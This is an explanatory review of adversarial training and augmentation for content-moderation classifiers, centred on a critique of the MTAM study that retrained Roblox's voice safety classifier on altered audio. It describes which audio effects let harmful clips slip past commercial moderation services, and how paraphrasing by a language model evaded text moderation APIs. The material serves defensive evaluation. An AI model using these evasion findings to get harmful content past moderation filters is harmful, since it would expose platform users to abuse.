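# Does training on adversarially altered examples make content moderation classifiers more robust?

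## How moderation classifiers are retrained and how robustness is measured

Content moderation is the practice of finding speech, text, images or video that break an online service's rules and deciding what to do about them. Large services cannot have a person check everything, so they use classifiers, which are machine-learning models that give each item a score for how likely it is to be harmful. In *Upgrading Our Voice Safety Classifier With 22 New Languages* (2026), the game company Roblox reported a peak load of 10,000 requests a second on its voice system.

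Moderation classifiers often miss harmful items that have been altered. Added noise, a shifted pitch or swapped letters can lower the classifier's score for an item even when a person can still understand it. Such changes are called transformations, and items as originally collected are clean data. Some transformations are deliberate, while others come from poor microphones or typing errors. The usual remedy is to transform some training examples in the same ways, keep their labels, and retrain the classifier. Whether this works depends partly on the classifier and partly on the test. Tests differ so much that a model that looks robust on one can fail badly on another.

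### From score to action

The service picks a score threshold, labels items above it "harmful", and lets the rest pass. The miss rate is the share of harmful items that the classifier labels harmless, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it labels harmful. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false positives, so a miss rate means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold.

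Roblox sets the thresholds of its current voice model to give a 1% false-positive rate in each language. At those thresholds, the model catches 67.9% of abusive English clips and about 30% of abusive Czech clips in the company's ordinary held-out data. Transforming the audio could lower these rates further.

Services respond differently to content that scores above the threshold. Typical audio moderation software blocks the item or warns users before they hear it (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *Metamorphic Testing for Audio Content Moderation Software*). Roblox feeds the classifier's output to a second model that chooses the consequence, starting with a warning to the speaker and escalating if the behaviour continues. A service can also send doubtful items to human reviewers. The choice of response affects how much harm an error does, since a false positive that takes ten seconds of a reviewer's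 time matters less than one that silences somebody.

### Two designs for audio

Voice classifiers have come in two designs since at least 2021, when *DeToxy*, a dataset of spoken toxicity, included a baseline of each.

In one design, a speech recogniser transcribes the audio and a text classifier scores the transcript. Most commercial services seem to work this way, as Wang and colleagues inferred from how the services respond to requests. A transformation can cause errors at either stage. Noise may make the recogniser transcribe the wrong words, and the text classifier may then reasonably score the incorrect transcript as harmless. *VoiceSHIELD-Small* (2026) puts the usual word error rate on noisy speech, meaning wrong, missing and added words as a share of those spoken, at 8 to 12%. If the speaker alters a word's pronunciation, the recogniser may transcribe the altered word accurately,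 but the text classifier may not match it to anything in its training data, even though a listener would understand it from context. Transcription also discards tone, which can make speech toxic by itself. ToxiAlert-Bench, the dataset that Ba, Yi and colleagues built for *Beyond Content*, has 6,728 clips that are toxic through tone alone.

In the other design, a single model scores the audio directly, without a transcript. Roblox chose this design because transcribing every conversation would have been too slow and too expensive, according to *Deploying ML for Voice Safety* (2024). A transformation of the audio acts directly on the patterns that the model uses. If the training data included nothing similar, the score may drop, and engineers have no transcript to show them what went wrong. Roblox also runs a speech detector first and passes on only the parts that contain speech, so a voice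 that the detector missed would never reach the classifier.

A model that classifies audio without transcribing it can still pick up transcription errors from its labels. Roblox began with almost no human-labelled audio, so it transcribed recordings and ran its text filter over the transcripts to get training labels. Some of the speech recogniser's mistakes therefore became wrong labels. In *Launching More Languages for Our Open-Source Voice Safety Model* (2025), the company acknowledged that such labels miss nuances of voice chat, and it added a later round of training on human labels. When a model is retrained on transformed audio, each transformed copy should keep the label of its clean clip, because running the copy through the labelling pipeline would bring back the errors that retraining should remove.

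Neither transcribing audio before classifying it nor classifying the sound directly is clearly better. *An Investigation Into Explainable Audio Hate Speech Detection* (2024) reports 77% accuracy for the first design and 71.43% for the second, although the second was better at marking where in a recording the hate speech occurred. *Seamless* (2023) argues for working on sound because recognition quality varies by language and intonation carries meaning. In *AudioGuard*, Kang, Fang and Li (2026) use both designs and combine the scores. None of these papers establishes which design is more robust to transformed audio.

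### Training on the average and training on the worst

Training a classifier means adjusting its internal numbers, $\theta$, to lower a loss, $\ell$, which is larger the more the classifier's output disagrees with the label. Let $x$ be an item, $y$ its label, and $f_\theta(x)$ the classifier's output. Let $T$ be the set of transformations the developer has chosen, and $t(x)$ the item after transformation $t$.

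Augmentation means adding transformed or synthetic examples, with their labels, to the training data. When the developer draws the transformations at random from $T$, with some probability for each, the objective is the average loss:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\;\ell\big(f_\theta(t(x)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Adversarial training is augmentation with examples chosen because they fool the model. In its strict form, it replaces the inner average with a maximum:

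$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\,\max_{t \in T}\;\ell\big(f_\theta(t(x)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) compares the two objectives. According to the paper, minimizing the average loss leaves classifiers fragile to small changes, while minimizing the maximum loss tends to lower performance on clean data, a drop known as the clean cost. The paper proposes an objective between the two that ignores a small, chosen share of the worst transformations.

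If a harmful clip has a loss of 0.1 with added noise, 0.2 with echo and 1.5 with shifted pitch, augmentation with equal weights minimizes the average, 0.6. Adversarial training minimizes only the largest loss, 1.5, until pitch is no longer the worst of the three. A fourth transformation outside $T$, with a loss of 4, changes neither the average nor the maximum, so nothing in the training directly reduces its loss. That loss may still fall if whatever helps with pitch also helps here, but only an experiment can establish that. Once the developer adds the fourth transformation to $T$, the average becomes 1.45 and the maximum 4, so both objectives include it. Similarly, unaltered items have weight in training only if $T$ includes "no change" or the developer mixes in clean examples separately.

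The set of alterations can also be narrower than its name suggests. *Training or Architecture?* (2021) describes image classifiers adversarially trained on rotated pictures. They stayed highly vulnerable to rotations when the software filled in the pixels by a different rule, though most people would see both versions as the same rotation. Developers also usually can't find the maximum, so they substitute a search, which limits the set to the alterations the search can reach. In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026), Rivas and Frank trained models to predict income from census-type records, a task far from moderation but documented in unusual detail. They nominally allowed a number to move by up to 0.3. But the training search took ten steps of 0.01 from the clean value, so, as they point out, it could not move a number by more than 0.10.

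Even a crude search for difficult training examples can make a classifier considerably more robust. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) shifted and rotated images slightly. For each training image, they tried ten random transformations and trained on the one with the highest loss, which made training about six times as slow. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, an exhaustive search for the worst shift and rotation cut an ordinary classifier's accuracy from 76% to 31%. Training on randomly transformed images raised that only to 34%. Their best defence, which combined worst-of-ten training with a vote over several transformed copies of the input, reached 56%. It is easier to search over small rotations of an image than over everything a person might do to a sentence, but the gap between 34% and 56% is still a reason to ask how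 developers picked their examples in any retraining experiment.

*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) compares two ways to train a model against several kinds of transformation. One uses only the worst example across all kinds, and the other uses the worst example of each kind. Either can unexpectedly improve protection against one kind while weakening it against another.

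### Four measurements

A full test of retraining needs separate results for harmful and harmless items, each in clean and transformed form, both before and after the classifier is retrained.

| | Clean | Transformed |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful items | Miss rate on ordinary harmful items. A rise is part of the clean cost. | Miss rate on altered harmful items. Retraining should lower this. |
| Harmless items | False-positive rate on ordinary harmless items. A rise is also clean cost, and usually affects the most people. | False-positive rate on altered harmless items. A rise may mean that the classifier now treats the alteration as a sign of harm. |

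The bottom right cell is easy to forget. If a developer transforms only harmful training examples, every noisy clip is labeled "harmful", and the easiest way for the classifier to lower its loss is to flag noisy clips. Such a classifier would detect transformed harmful speech very well, but it would also flag harmless speech with traffic in the background.

Robustness tests commonly leave out harmless items. *NoisyHate* (2023), for example, is a benchmark made up entirely of toxic comments, with alterations written by real people. At a threshold of 0.5, Google's Perspective API caught 81.4% of the unaltered comments, the lowest share of any model tested, and 67.2% of the altered ones, the highest share. A program that flagged everything would score 100% on both. The benchmark therefore measures how much each model's detection rate falls at that threshold when comments are altered, but not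 how often the model flags harmless comments.

A single summary number can hide changes that cancel out. Achara and Chhabra (2025), in *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, paraphrased comments and measured robustness as the difference between the share flagged before and the share flagged after. If ten comments change from flagged to not flagged and ten change the other way, that difference is zero. They also published the changes in each direction. After a language model paraphrased the comments, OpenAI's, Clarifai's and Perspective's classifiers labeled as safe most of those they had first labeled unsafe. For Google's other moderation service, changes were about equally common in both directions.

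### Items the model first got right

Many papers report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which a search finds a transformation that fools the model. The search usually starts from items the model had classified correctly. Rivas and Frank define the rate this way, and Wang and colleagues likewise built their tests from clips that the systems had flagged in unaltered form. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of a transformation, since a transformation cannot cause a miss on an item the model had already missed. However, it excludes every earlier error, so the original model's miss rate on the unaltered test items is zero by construction.

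A model's error rate under attack can be much higher than its attack success rate. After adversarial training, the simpler of Rivas and Frank's two models had an attack success rate of 2.37% under their strongest attack. Its balanced accuracy on the same attacked data, which is the average of its accuracy on each of the two classes, was 71.88%, an error of about 28%. The error was so much higher because the model already made most of these mistakes on clean data, where its balanced accuracy was 74.02%.

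The attack success rate can rank two classifiers in the wrong order because it counts only the items each classifier caught before they were altered. For example, the original classifier might catch 80 of 100 harmful clips and miss 16 of those 80 after transformation, an attack success rate of 20%. If the retrained one catches 50 and then misses 5 of them, its rate is 10%, so it looks twice as robust. But if neither catches a transformed clip whose clean version it missed, the original still catches 64 transformed clips and the retrained one 45. Counting misses over all the harmful items avoids this error.

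### Held-out transformations and re-attack

Both training objectives cover only the transformations in the training set, so testing on those transformations gives little evidence of how a model will handle new ones. That requires a held-out transformation, a kind used in testing but not in training. The difficulty of the test depends on how much the held-out transformation differs from the training ones. For a model retrained on noise and echo, an accent is a much harder test than a higher level of the same noise. All copies of a recording should also be kept together, in either the training data or the test data. Otherwise the model may score well on a test clip because it trained on the same sentence with a different effect applied.

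Measured robustness also depends on which model the test examples were made to fool. A fixed test set consists of transformed examples prepared in advance, while in a re-attack the tester runs a new search against the retrained model. In *Better Robustness by More Coverage*, Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020) compared the two methods on a classifier of film reviews, using an automatic search that swaps words for synonyms until the label flips. The search cut the original model's accuracy to 3.48%. They then retrained the model on the same data, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. The new model scored 76.64% on the fixed set of examples made against the original model, but 1.64% under re-attack.

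The second model scored higher on the fixed set without being more robust. The examples had been selected because they fooled the first model, so any model that made slightly different mistakes would score higher on them. Developers need to compare a gain on such a set with the gain from plain retraining under a new seed before they credit the augmentation. The problem is milder when the developer adds noise or an echo without checking whether it fools the model, because the examples are then not selected for the model's failures.

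Si and colleagues' conclusion that conventional augmentation with adversarial examples is ineffective under re-attack seems too strong for their own results. It is fair for the film reviews, where one model's accuracy under re-attack rose only from 1.64% to 3.07% and another's fell slightly under a second search method. On a news-topic dataset, however, augmentation raised accuracy under re-attack from 25.53% to 44.61% with one search method and from 47.50% to 66.97% with the other.

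The right test for a moderation classifier depends on who is trying to evade it. A fixed test set approximates people who copy a trick from a forum, while a re-attack approximates people who post, see what gets through and try again. For the second group, the average miss rate across transformations is also the wrong measure because, as *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) argues, an adversary picks whichever transformation works best on each item. If three transformations each get a different 10% of harmful clips through, the average miss rate is 10%, but an adversary who can choose among them could get 30% through.

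A search can also change what an item means. Achara and Chhabra read a sample of their paraphrases and found that 19 of 200 harmful comments from one source had become harmless, as had 16 of 100 from another. The test counts it as an error when a classifier correctly lets these through. If such items go into the training data with their old labels, the classifier learns to flag harmless text.

### What a small rise in false positives costs

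Harmful items are rare on most services, so even a small rise in the false-positive rate can add many errors. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 clips, of which 10,000 (1%) are harmful, and someone has altered 1,000 of the harmful ones. Retraining cuts the miss rate on the altered clips from 60% to 5%, so the service misses 50 of them instead of 600. But the false-positive rate on the 990,000 harmless clips rises from 1% to 3%, which adds 19,800 false alarms to the original 9,900.

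That is 36 extra false alarms for each extra catch. Reviewing all the extra false alarms would take 55 hours at ten seconds a clip. To keep them from outnumbering the extra catches, the false-positive rate could rise by no more than about 0.06 of a percentage point. A rise of 6.1 percentage points in the miss rate on the 9,000 untransformed harmful clips would also be enough by itself to cancel the 550 extra catches.

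Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on the harm and on the consequence of a flag. A service might well accept 36 needless reviews to stop one credible threat, but not 36 needless suspensions to stop one swear word. It can also raise the threshold after retraining until the false-positive rate is back at 1%, then measure how much of the gain remains. This is the fairest comparison, and it requires the classifier's scores as well as its final labels.

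The same arithmetic explains why results from one setting do not carry over to another. In Roblox's published results, its current model has a precision (the share of flagged items that are harmful) of 68.5% for English, which implies that about 3% of the English test clips were abusive. In a stream with 1% abuse, the same model at the same threshold would have a precision of about 41%. Roblox warned similarly about its first model that violations are rarer in all voice chat than in reported clips, so more of the flags are likely to be wrong when a classifier checks everything. It therefore started with cautious thresholds.

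### Rates measured on few items

A rate from a small test is an estimate, and a confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit it reasonably well. The textbook interval, the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, fails just where retraining experiments tend to end up. With no errors in 20 clips it has a width of zero, as if 20 clips had proved that the classifier never fails. The Wilson interval behaves better. For a measured rate $\hat p$ on $n$ items, with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, it runs between

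$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 0 errors in 20, the interval is 0 to 16%. For 1 in 20 it is about 1% to 24%, and for 12 in 20 it is 39% to 78%. A fall in the error rate from 60% to 5% is therefore clear even with 20 clips in each group, because the two intervals don't overlap. MTAM, the audio retraining experiment by Wang and colleagues, used test groups of about that size.

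Small tests are well suited to detecting the benefit of retraining but poorly suited to detecting a rise in false positives. A classifier with a true false-positive rate of 1% has an 82% chance of making no errors on 20 harmless clips, and one with a rate of 3% has a 54% chance. Twenty clips can therefore hardly distinguish the two, though in the invented example the difference was 19,800 false alarms. Estimating a rate near 1% to within 0.05 percentage points takes roughly 150,000 harmless clips.

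The formula also assumes that items are independent. Twelve transformed copies of each of 20 recordings make 240 test clips, but these clips come from only 20 recordings, so an interval computed with $n = 240$ would usually be too narrow.

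## Retraining a voice classifier on altered audio: the MTAM experiment

MTAM is a method for testing whether audio moderation systems still catch harmful speech after someone has altered the sound. Wang and colleagues presented it at ASE, a software engineering conference, in November 2025. They used it mainly to find failures in existing systems, but they also retrained one voice classifier made by Roblox on altered clips and tested it again.

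After retraining, the classifier's miss rate on altered harmful clips fell from 59% to 6.7% across the whole results table, and its false-positive rate on altered harmless clips rose from 1.3% to 4.0%. The drop in misses is far too large to be chance. How much of the drop reflects greater robustness is less clear, because the classifier would probably have missed nearly half of the clips it originally missed even if they had not been altered.

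### Testing by comparing two outputs

Software testers normally compare a program's output with the correct answer, but sometimes that answer is unknown or impractical to get. Testers call this the oracle problem. Metamorphic testing gets around it by changing an input in a way that should affect the output predictably. Suppose a program computes sines. A tester may not know the sine of 1.2 but knows that it equals the sine of π − 1.2, so if the program gives two different answers, at least one is wrong. Such a rule is called a metamorphic relation. *Metamorphic Testing* (2020), the original proposal, suggests building new tests from old ones that the program seemed to pass, to look for errors that the old ones missed.

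With language models, the usual relation is that a change that preserves meaning, such as a paraphrase, should leave the label alone, according to *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026). For a moderation classifier $f$, a harmful item $x$ and a transformation $t$, the relation is:

$$f(x) = \text{harmful} \;\Rightarrow\; f(t(x)) = \text{harmful}$$

*MTTM* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) had already tested text moderation this way, and MTAM extends the idea to audio. The method is practical because a person labels each clip once and every altered copy keeps that label.

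A classifier can satisfy a metamorphic relation and still be wrong, for example by missing both a harmful clip and its altered copy. A broken relation may also be a false alarm, because the alteration may have changed the clip's meaning. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports a manual check of 967 apparent failures, of which only 62% were real. The quality of a metamorphic test therefore depends on how well its designers choose the transformations and on whether people check the results.

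### Where the fourteen transformations came from

Wang and colleagues wanted transformations that people really use, so they started with a pilot study. They collected 2,000 clips from YouTube, WeChat, Bilibili and TikTok that seemed to have been altered to get past moderation. Twenty annotators then judged whether each clip was toxic, whether someone had altered it on purpose, and how. Of the 2,000 clips, 1,603 passed this check, 54% of them in English and the rest in Chinese. The researchers went through the toxic ones and, drawing also on earlier papers about audio processing, arrived at fourteen transformations in three groups:

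- **Basic changes to the signal:** speed, position in stereo space, pitch, added noise or repetition, and loudness.
- **Compound changes, which combine basic ones:** compression (evening out loud and quiet parts), ring modulation (which gives a metallic sound), bass boost, tremolo, distortion, echo and reverb.
- **Changes to the speech itself:** similar-sounding words or accents, and harmless pauses and repetitions.

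Starting from real clips is a clear strength, because most robustness papers choose their transformations from a software library, and there is no particular reason to think that people trying to evade a filter use the same ones. But clips that are still online are ones that moderation has not removed, so tricks that the platforms already catch will be underrepresented. The paper also doesn't report how common each transformation was, and its averages weight them all equally.

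The results tables cover thirteen of the fourteen alterations, leaving out loudness. The researchers tested pauses and repetitions only in Chinese because they found them hard to produce in English at scale.

### Whether people could still understand the clips

For the main tests, the researchers used synthetic speech instead of recordings of people. They took written insults, pornographic text and spam from existing datasets, ran them through a speech synthesizer, and altered the resulting audio to produce 22,071 clips.

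Three annotators rated a random sample of 2,000 pairs, each an altered clip and its original, on a scale from 1 to 5. They heard one clip at a time in shuffled order, so they could not use the original to work out what the altered version contained. The mean ratings were 4.91 for toxicity, 4.29 for how recognizable the clip was and 4.07 for how closely the alteration matched what real users do. Agreement between annotators was high, at 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

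These ratings make it unlikely that the clips had generally become harmless or unintelligible. But the paper gives only overall means, not ratings for each transformation, so a single transformation could still have had that effect. If the sample had equal numbers of clips from all fourteen transformations, and thirteen of them averaged 4.5 for recognizability, the last could have averaged about 1.6 and the overall mean would still be 4.29. This matters most for ring modulation, which caused high miss rates in nearly every system. If people also struggle to make out ring-modulated speech, some of those misses are not failures, and training a classifier to flag such clips is less useful than it looks.

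### Five commercial services

The researchers tested five commercial moderation services, two in English and three in Chinese. For each service, they started with 100 unaltered clips in each category and kept the ones it flagged. They altered those clips and counted how many the service then labelled harmless.

| Service | Language | Unaltered clips flagged, out of 100 in each category | Average miss rate after alteration |
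|---|---|---|---|
| Gladia | English | 79 abusive, 60 pornographic | 38.6% |
| Assembly AI | English | 88 abusive, 99 pornographic | 18.3% |
| Baidu | Chinese | 86 insulting, 97 pornographic, 50 spam | 35.1% |
| NextData | Chinese | 96 insulting, 97 pornographic, 48 spam | 16.7% |
| Tencent | Chinese | 53 pornographic, 33 spam | 51.1% |

The abstract introduces these miss rates with "up to", but the body of the paper describes them as averages. Rates for single transformations go much higher and differ a lot between services. One transformation got every insulting clip past one of the Chinese services but only 3.3% past another.

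The miss rates understate how much harmful audio gets through because they exclude clips that a service missed before they were altered. Tencent flagged 53 of the 100 unaltered pornographic clips. Its miss rates for altered pornography average about 46%, so it would catch roughly 28 of the original 100 and miss about 72, including the 47 it had already missed unaltered.

The exact averages are uncertain. For each of the five services, a plain mean of the printed rows is 0.2 to 5 percentage points lower than the reported figure, and the paper doesn't explain how it weighted the rows. Some percentages also don't fit the listed clip counts. Tencent's spam results include a miss rate of 7.7%, or 1 in 13, which no whole number of clips out of 33 can produce. These discrepancies don't change the broad finding that ordinary audio effects get a substantial share of harmful clips past commercial services.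 But this part of the study altered only harmful clips, so it doesn't measure how often the services flag harmless speech with the same effects.

### The Roblox classifier

Wang and colleagues could not retrain the commercial services, because customers can send them audio but cannot access the models. They instead retrained the Roblox voice safety classifier, which anyone can download.

The paper cites the first version of Roblox's voice classifier, which was the one available in December 2024. Roblox built it by further training WavLM base plus, a general-purpose speech model, on 2,374 hours of voice chat with automatically generated labels. It has 94.6 million parameters and gives each clip six scores: profanity, dating and sexting, racism, bullying, other violations, and no violation. A clip can score highly on several at once.

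Two published results for this first version differ widely but are compatible. Its average precision, which summarizes precision across all thresholds, was 94.48% on a test set of 9,795 human-labelled clips. When Roblox released the second version in April 2025, it reported that the first had caught only 30.9% of abusive English voice chat at a 1% false-positive rate. More than half of the 9,795 clips were violations, which makes high precision much easier to achieve, and a 1% false-positive rate requires a strict threshold.

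The later versions perform considerably better. The second covers eight languages and catches 59.1% of abusive English speech at the same false-positive rate. The third, released in June 2026, covers 30 languages and has 320 million parameters. Roblox trained it on 250,000 hours of machine-labeled audio and 29,000 hours of human-labeled audio, over a hundred times as much as the first. Roblox reports that it catches 61% of abuse when languages are weighted by their use on the service. ROOST, a nonprofit that promotes open-source safety tools, now distributes it too. None of the three model cards reports a test on deliberately altered audio, so it is unknown whether the newest version shares the weaknesses that Wang and colleagues found in the first.

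### The retraining experiment

The researchers made 100 pornographic, 100 insulting and 100 non-toxic clips for most of the transformations. They made twice as many for pitch shift, because they shifted it both up and down, and three times as many for similar-sounding words, because that group covers substituted words, Indian-accented speech and Singaporean-accented speech. Of the 4,500 clips in total, they used 900 (20%) for training and another 900 for testing, with the three classes in equal numbers in each set. They then fine-tuned the classifier with the default settings, continuing its training from where Roblox had stopped.

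This was augmentation rather than adversarial training, because the researchers didn't choose training clips based on whether they fooled the model. The test set includes every altered clip, whether or not the original model classified it correctly, so the result doesn't have the problem that Si and colleagues found with test examples selected to fool one model.

The table gives the error rates before and after retraining. The number of test clips is calculated from the description of the data, and the last row gives their total.

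| Transformation | Test clips per class | Insults missed | Pornography missed | Harmless clips flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed change | 20 | 25% → 0% | 50% → 5% | 0% → 0% |
| Stereo panning | 20 | 20% → 0% | 35% → 10% | 0% → 0% |
| Pitch shift | 40 | 60% → 7.5% | 77.5% → 2.5% | 0% → 7.5% |
| Noise | 20 | 35% → 0% | 60% → 10% | 0% → 0% |
| Compression | 20 | 20% → 0% | 35% → 10% | 0% → 0% |
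| Ring modulation | 20 | 95% → 5% | 100% → 15% | 5% → 10% |
| Bass boost | 20 | 100% → 40% | 100% → 5% | 0% → 0% |
| Tremolo | 20 | 40% → 5% | 80% → 10% | 5% → 5% |
| Distortion | 20 | 60% → 5% | 65% → 0% | 0% → 5% |
| Echo | 20 | 20% → 0% | 60% → 5% | 0% → 5% |
| Reverb | 20 | 35% → 5% | 50% → 10% | 5% → 0% |
| Similar-sounding words and accents | 60 | 95% → 11.7% | 41.7% → 1.7% | 1.7% → 6.7% |
| **All clips** | **300** | **57% → 7.3%** | **61% → 6%** | **1.3% → 4%** |

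All 24 miss rates fell. The classifier missed 354 of the 600 altered harmful clips before retraining and 40 afterwards.

### "Nearly 0%"

In the table, the retrained model missed 40 of 600 clips, or 6.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 9% if the clips were independent. This doesn't support the abstract's figure of "nearly 0%" or the statement in the text that the retrained model "is never deceived". Only six of the table's 24 miss rates are zero. Five of those are based on 20 insulting clips each and the sixth on 20 pornographic clips, and no errors in 20 clips is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 16%.

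Bass boost is the clearest exception. The retrained classifier still missed 22 insulting clips overall, including 8 of the 20 with boosted bass. The table gives the bass boost miss rate as "40", without a decimal place. This can't be a misprint of 4.0, because missing even one clip in 20 would be 5%. Oddly, the classifier missed only one of the 20 pornographic clips with boosted bass. The paper doesn't explain the gap, and some of it may be luck because the groups are so small.

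The abstract may describe a different model from the one in the table. The caption mentions two training sets, but the table has results for only one. The text calls the model trained on 20% of the data "comparably robust", which suggests a comparison with a model trained on more. If Wang and colleagues trained that second model and it reached nearly 0%, they left its results out of the paper.

Even so, a drop from 59% to 6.7% is a big improvement from 900 training clips. Someone running a voice service would want it if it holds up outside this test and does little harm to the classifier's performance elsewhere.

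### What happened to harmless speech

After retraining, the classifier wrongly flagged 12 of the 300 altered harmless clips, up from 4. Errors rose from 0 to 3 of 40 for pitch shift, from 1 to 2 of 20 for ring modulation, and from 1 to 4 of 60 for similar-sounding words and accents. They also rose by one each for distortion and echo, and fell by one for reverb.

That is a threefold increase, but from a small number of errors. Both versions of the classifier presumably faced the same clips, so they are best compared on the clips where they disagree. The paper doesn't publish those counts, but its table implies that retraining introduced between 9 and 12 new false positives and removed between 1 and 4. If retraining had no real effect, a split at least this uneven would occur between 2% and 8% of the time, depending on the exact counts. So the rise is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.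 Wang and colleagues acknowledge "a slight decrease" in accuracy on non-toxic audio and consider it acceptable given the gain on toxic audio.

Whether it is acceptable depends on how common altered harmless speech is. Gamers use voice changers for fun, and cheap microphones distort speech. The accent clips, which make up two of the three variants in their row, are more worrying because people who naturally speak with an accent aren't trying to evade moderation. The paper combines the results for the three variants, so we can't tell whether the four flagged clips were accented. Anyone planning to retrain a live system this way should first find out, using many more than 60 clips.

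Part of the gain may also come from the classifier flagging clips more readily, whether or not they are harmful. Two thirds of the training clips were harmful, compared with a few percent at most in ordinary voice chat. Training on such a mixture tends to raise all scores, which has much the same effect as lowering the threshold. This seems unlikely to explain a drop of 52 percentage points by itself, but the paper doesn't report the thresholds or compare the two versions at the same false-positive rate.

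According to the abstract, the retrained model kept its accuracy on unaltered speech ("on the original test set"), but the paper gives no figure for this, and the retraining table has no row for unaltered clips. The closest substitutes are the rows for stereo panning and compression, which barely affected the classifier. In those rows, it flagged no harmless clips before or after retraining, and it missed fewer harmful ones after retraining. This is consistent with the abstract, but a test with only 20 harmless clips per row could easily miss a rise of a few percentage points in the false alarm rate. On a large service, such a rise could add many more false alarms than correct detections.

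The paper also has no results on real voice chat. The classifier learned from thousands of hours of people talking, often with background noise and game sounds. Fine-tuning on 900 clips of synthetic speech could have made it less accurate on real speech, and a test made entirely of synthetic speech would not reveal this. Wang and colleagues released their code and data, so other researchers could repeat the training and test the classifier on real voice chat.

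### Robustness, or familiarity with the test speech?

The results for stereo panning and compression also suggest that much of the improvement has little to do with alterations. In the earlier test of existing systems, Wang and colleagues included an open model that appears to be the same Roblox classifier, and they altered only clips it had already caught. The model missed none of these clips after panning and about 1% after compression.

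The retraining test includes every clip. Before retraining, the classifier missed 20% of insults and 35% of pornography when the clips were panned, and the same shares when they were compressed. If these two alterations hardly ever turn a catch into a miss, the classifier would also have missed nearly all of those clips unaltered. That would fit with 20% and 35% being the lowest starting miss rates for insults and pornography, because other alterations would add to the misses the classifier already makes on unaltered clips.

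If the same share of clips in every row were misses from the start, they would include 60 insulting and 105 pornographic clips, or 165 of the 354 original misses (47%). This estimate is rough. In Wang and colleagues' test on unaltered clips, the open model missed 6 of 100 abusive clips and 29 of 100 pornographic ones, and using the 6% rate would make the estimate for insulting clips much lower.

Retraining also fixed most of these basic misses. On panned and compressed clips, missed insults fell from 4 of 20 to none, and missed pornography from 7 of 20 to 2. The classifier probably improved because it became familiar with this kind of clip. It had first been trained on live voice chat, with labels based on Roblox's rules, but the researchers tested it on synthesized speech with their own labels. Retraining on nine hundred examples would have taught it what the synthesizer sounds like and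 what these researchers count as pornographic, regardless of the effects they had added.

The experiment measures the combined effect of altering the training data and of training on this type of speech at all. To separate these effects, the researchers could have fine-tuned a second copy of the classifier on 900 unaltered synthetic clips and tested it on the same altered clips. Any advantage of the copy trained on altered clips would then be due to the alterations.

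Familiarity can't easily explain all of the improvement. The original classifier missed 19 of 20 ring-modulated insults and 57 of 60 insults with similar-sounding words or accents, far above any plausible baseline miss rate. After retraining, it missed 1 of the ring-modulated insults and 7 of the others. Training on altered examples very probably helped with these insults.

The gain may also not carry over to speech from other synthesizers, let alone to human speech, which is most of what a voice service moderates. In *On the Emotion Understanding of Synthesized Speech* (2026), emotion classifiers trained on a mix of human and synthesized speech reached 88.73% accuracy on synthesized speech like that in their training data, but generalized poorly to speech from synthesizers not used in training. The problem may be smaller in moderation, which relies more on words.

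### The same sentence in training and testing

Each sentence in the MTAM data probably appears in many altered versions, and the paper doesn't state whether the researchers kept all versions of a sentence together when they split the clips into training and test sets. If they split the clips at random, the classifier may simply have recognized some test sentences from its training data.

This overlap between training and test sentences could affect almost the whole test. Assume that the same 100 sentences per class were used for all fifteen versions (ten single ones, two for pitch and three for similar-sounding words and accents) and that each altered clip had a 20% chance of going into the training set. The chance that at least one of the fourteen other versions of a test clip's sentence was in the training data is then $1 - 0.8^{14}$, or about 96%.

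This kind of overlap has also inflated results in other fields. *UniqueShip* (2026) examined two datasets for recognizing ships from underwater sound, where the usual random split puts recordings of the same ship in both training and test data. When the researchers kept all of a ship's recordings in either the training or the test data, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell by 13 to 14 points on one dataset and by 61 on the other. *Class-Dependent Hybrid Data Augmentation for Multiclass Migraine Classification under Severe Class Imbalance* (2026) describes the same mistake in medical data, where researchers generated extra examples before splitting the data.

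Two rows of the table suggest, but only weakly, that Wang and colleagues avoided this. The starting miss rates for panning match those for compression, on both insults and pornography. This would be expected if the test clips in both rows came from the same 20 sentences per class, which would leave the other sentences for training. If each row had used a separate random draw, both pairs would match only about one time in forty.

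It would also have a drawback, because the 300 test clips in each class would then come from just 20 sentences, and 20 insults are not many to represent all the ways people insult each other.

### Alterations that the classifier had not trained on

All twelve kinds of alteration in the test were also in the training data, so the experiment gives no evidence on how the classifier handles kinds it wasn't trained on. The existing recordings would have been enough to test this, by training on eleven kinds, testing on the twelfth, and repeating for each. Training on the basic changes and testing on the compound ones would be particularly informative, because Wang and colleagues describe compound changes as combinations of basic ones. A classifier that had learned to handle the basic changes might also handle their combinations. If it didn't, each new combination would need its own training examples.

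The paper also reports no new attacks on the retrained models. Wang and colleagues ran attacks that search for a way to fool a particular model, but they report results only for models before retraining. Two of these attacks use the model's internal numbers to calculate which tiny changes to the sound would most increase its error. The stronger of the two succeeded on 90.5% of English clips. Two other attacks, which used only the model's outputs, succeeded on 35% and 10.5%. MTAM succeeded on 57.2% in the same comparison, although the paper gives its highest rate on open models as 45.7% in the abstract and 49.3% in another passage.

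The researchers consider attacks that need a model's internal numbers to be of limited use, because commercial services keep theirs secret. This is a fair point about those services, but it applies less to the classifier they retrained, which Roblox publishes for anyone to download. A small platform that used it unchanged would be exposed to these attacks. Retraining on echo and bass boost might not help at all against changes calculated for the model. The researchers could have tested this by running the same four attacks on the retrained version.

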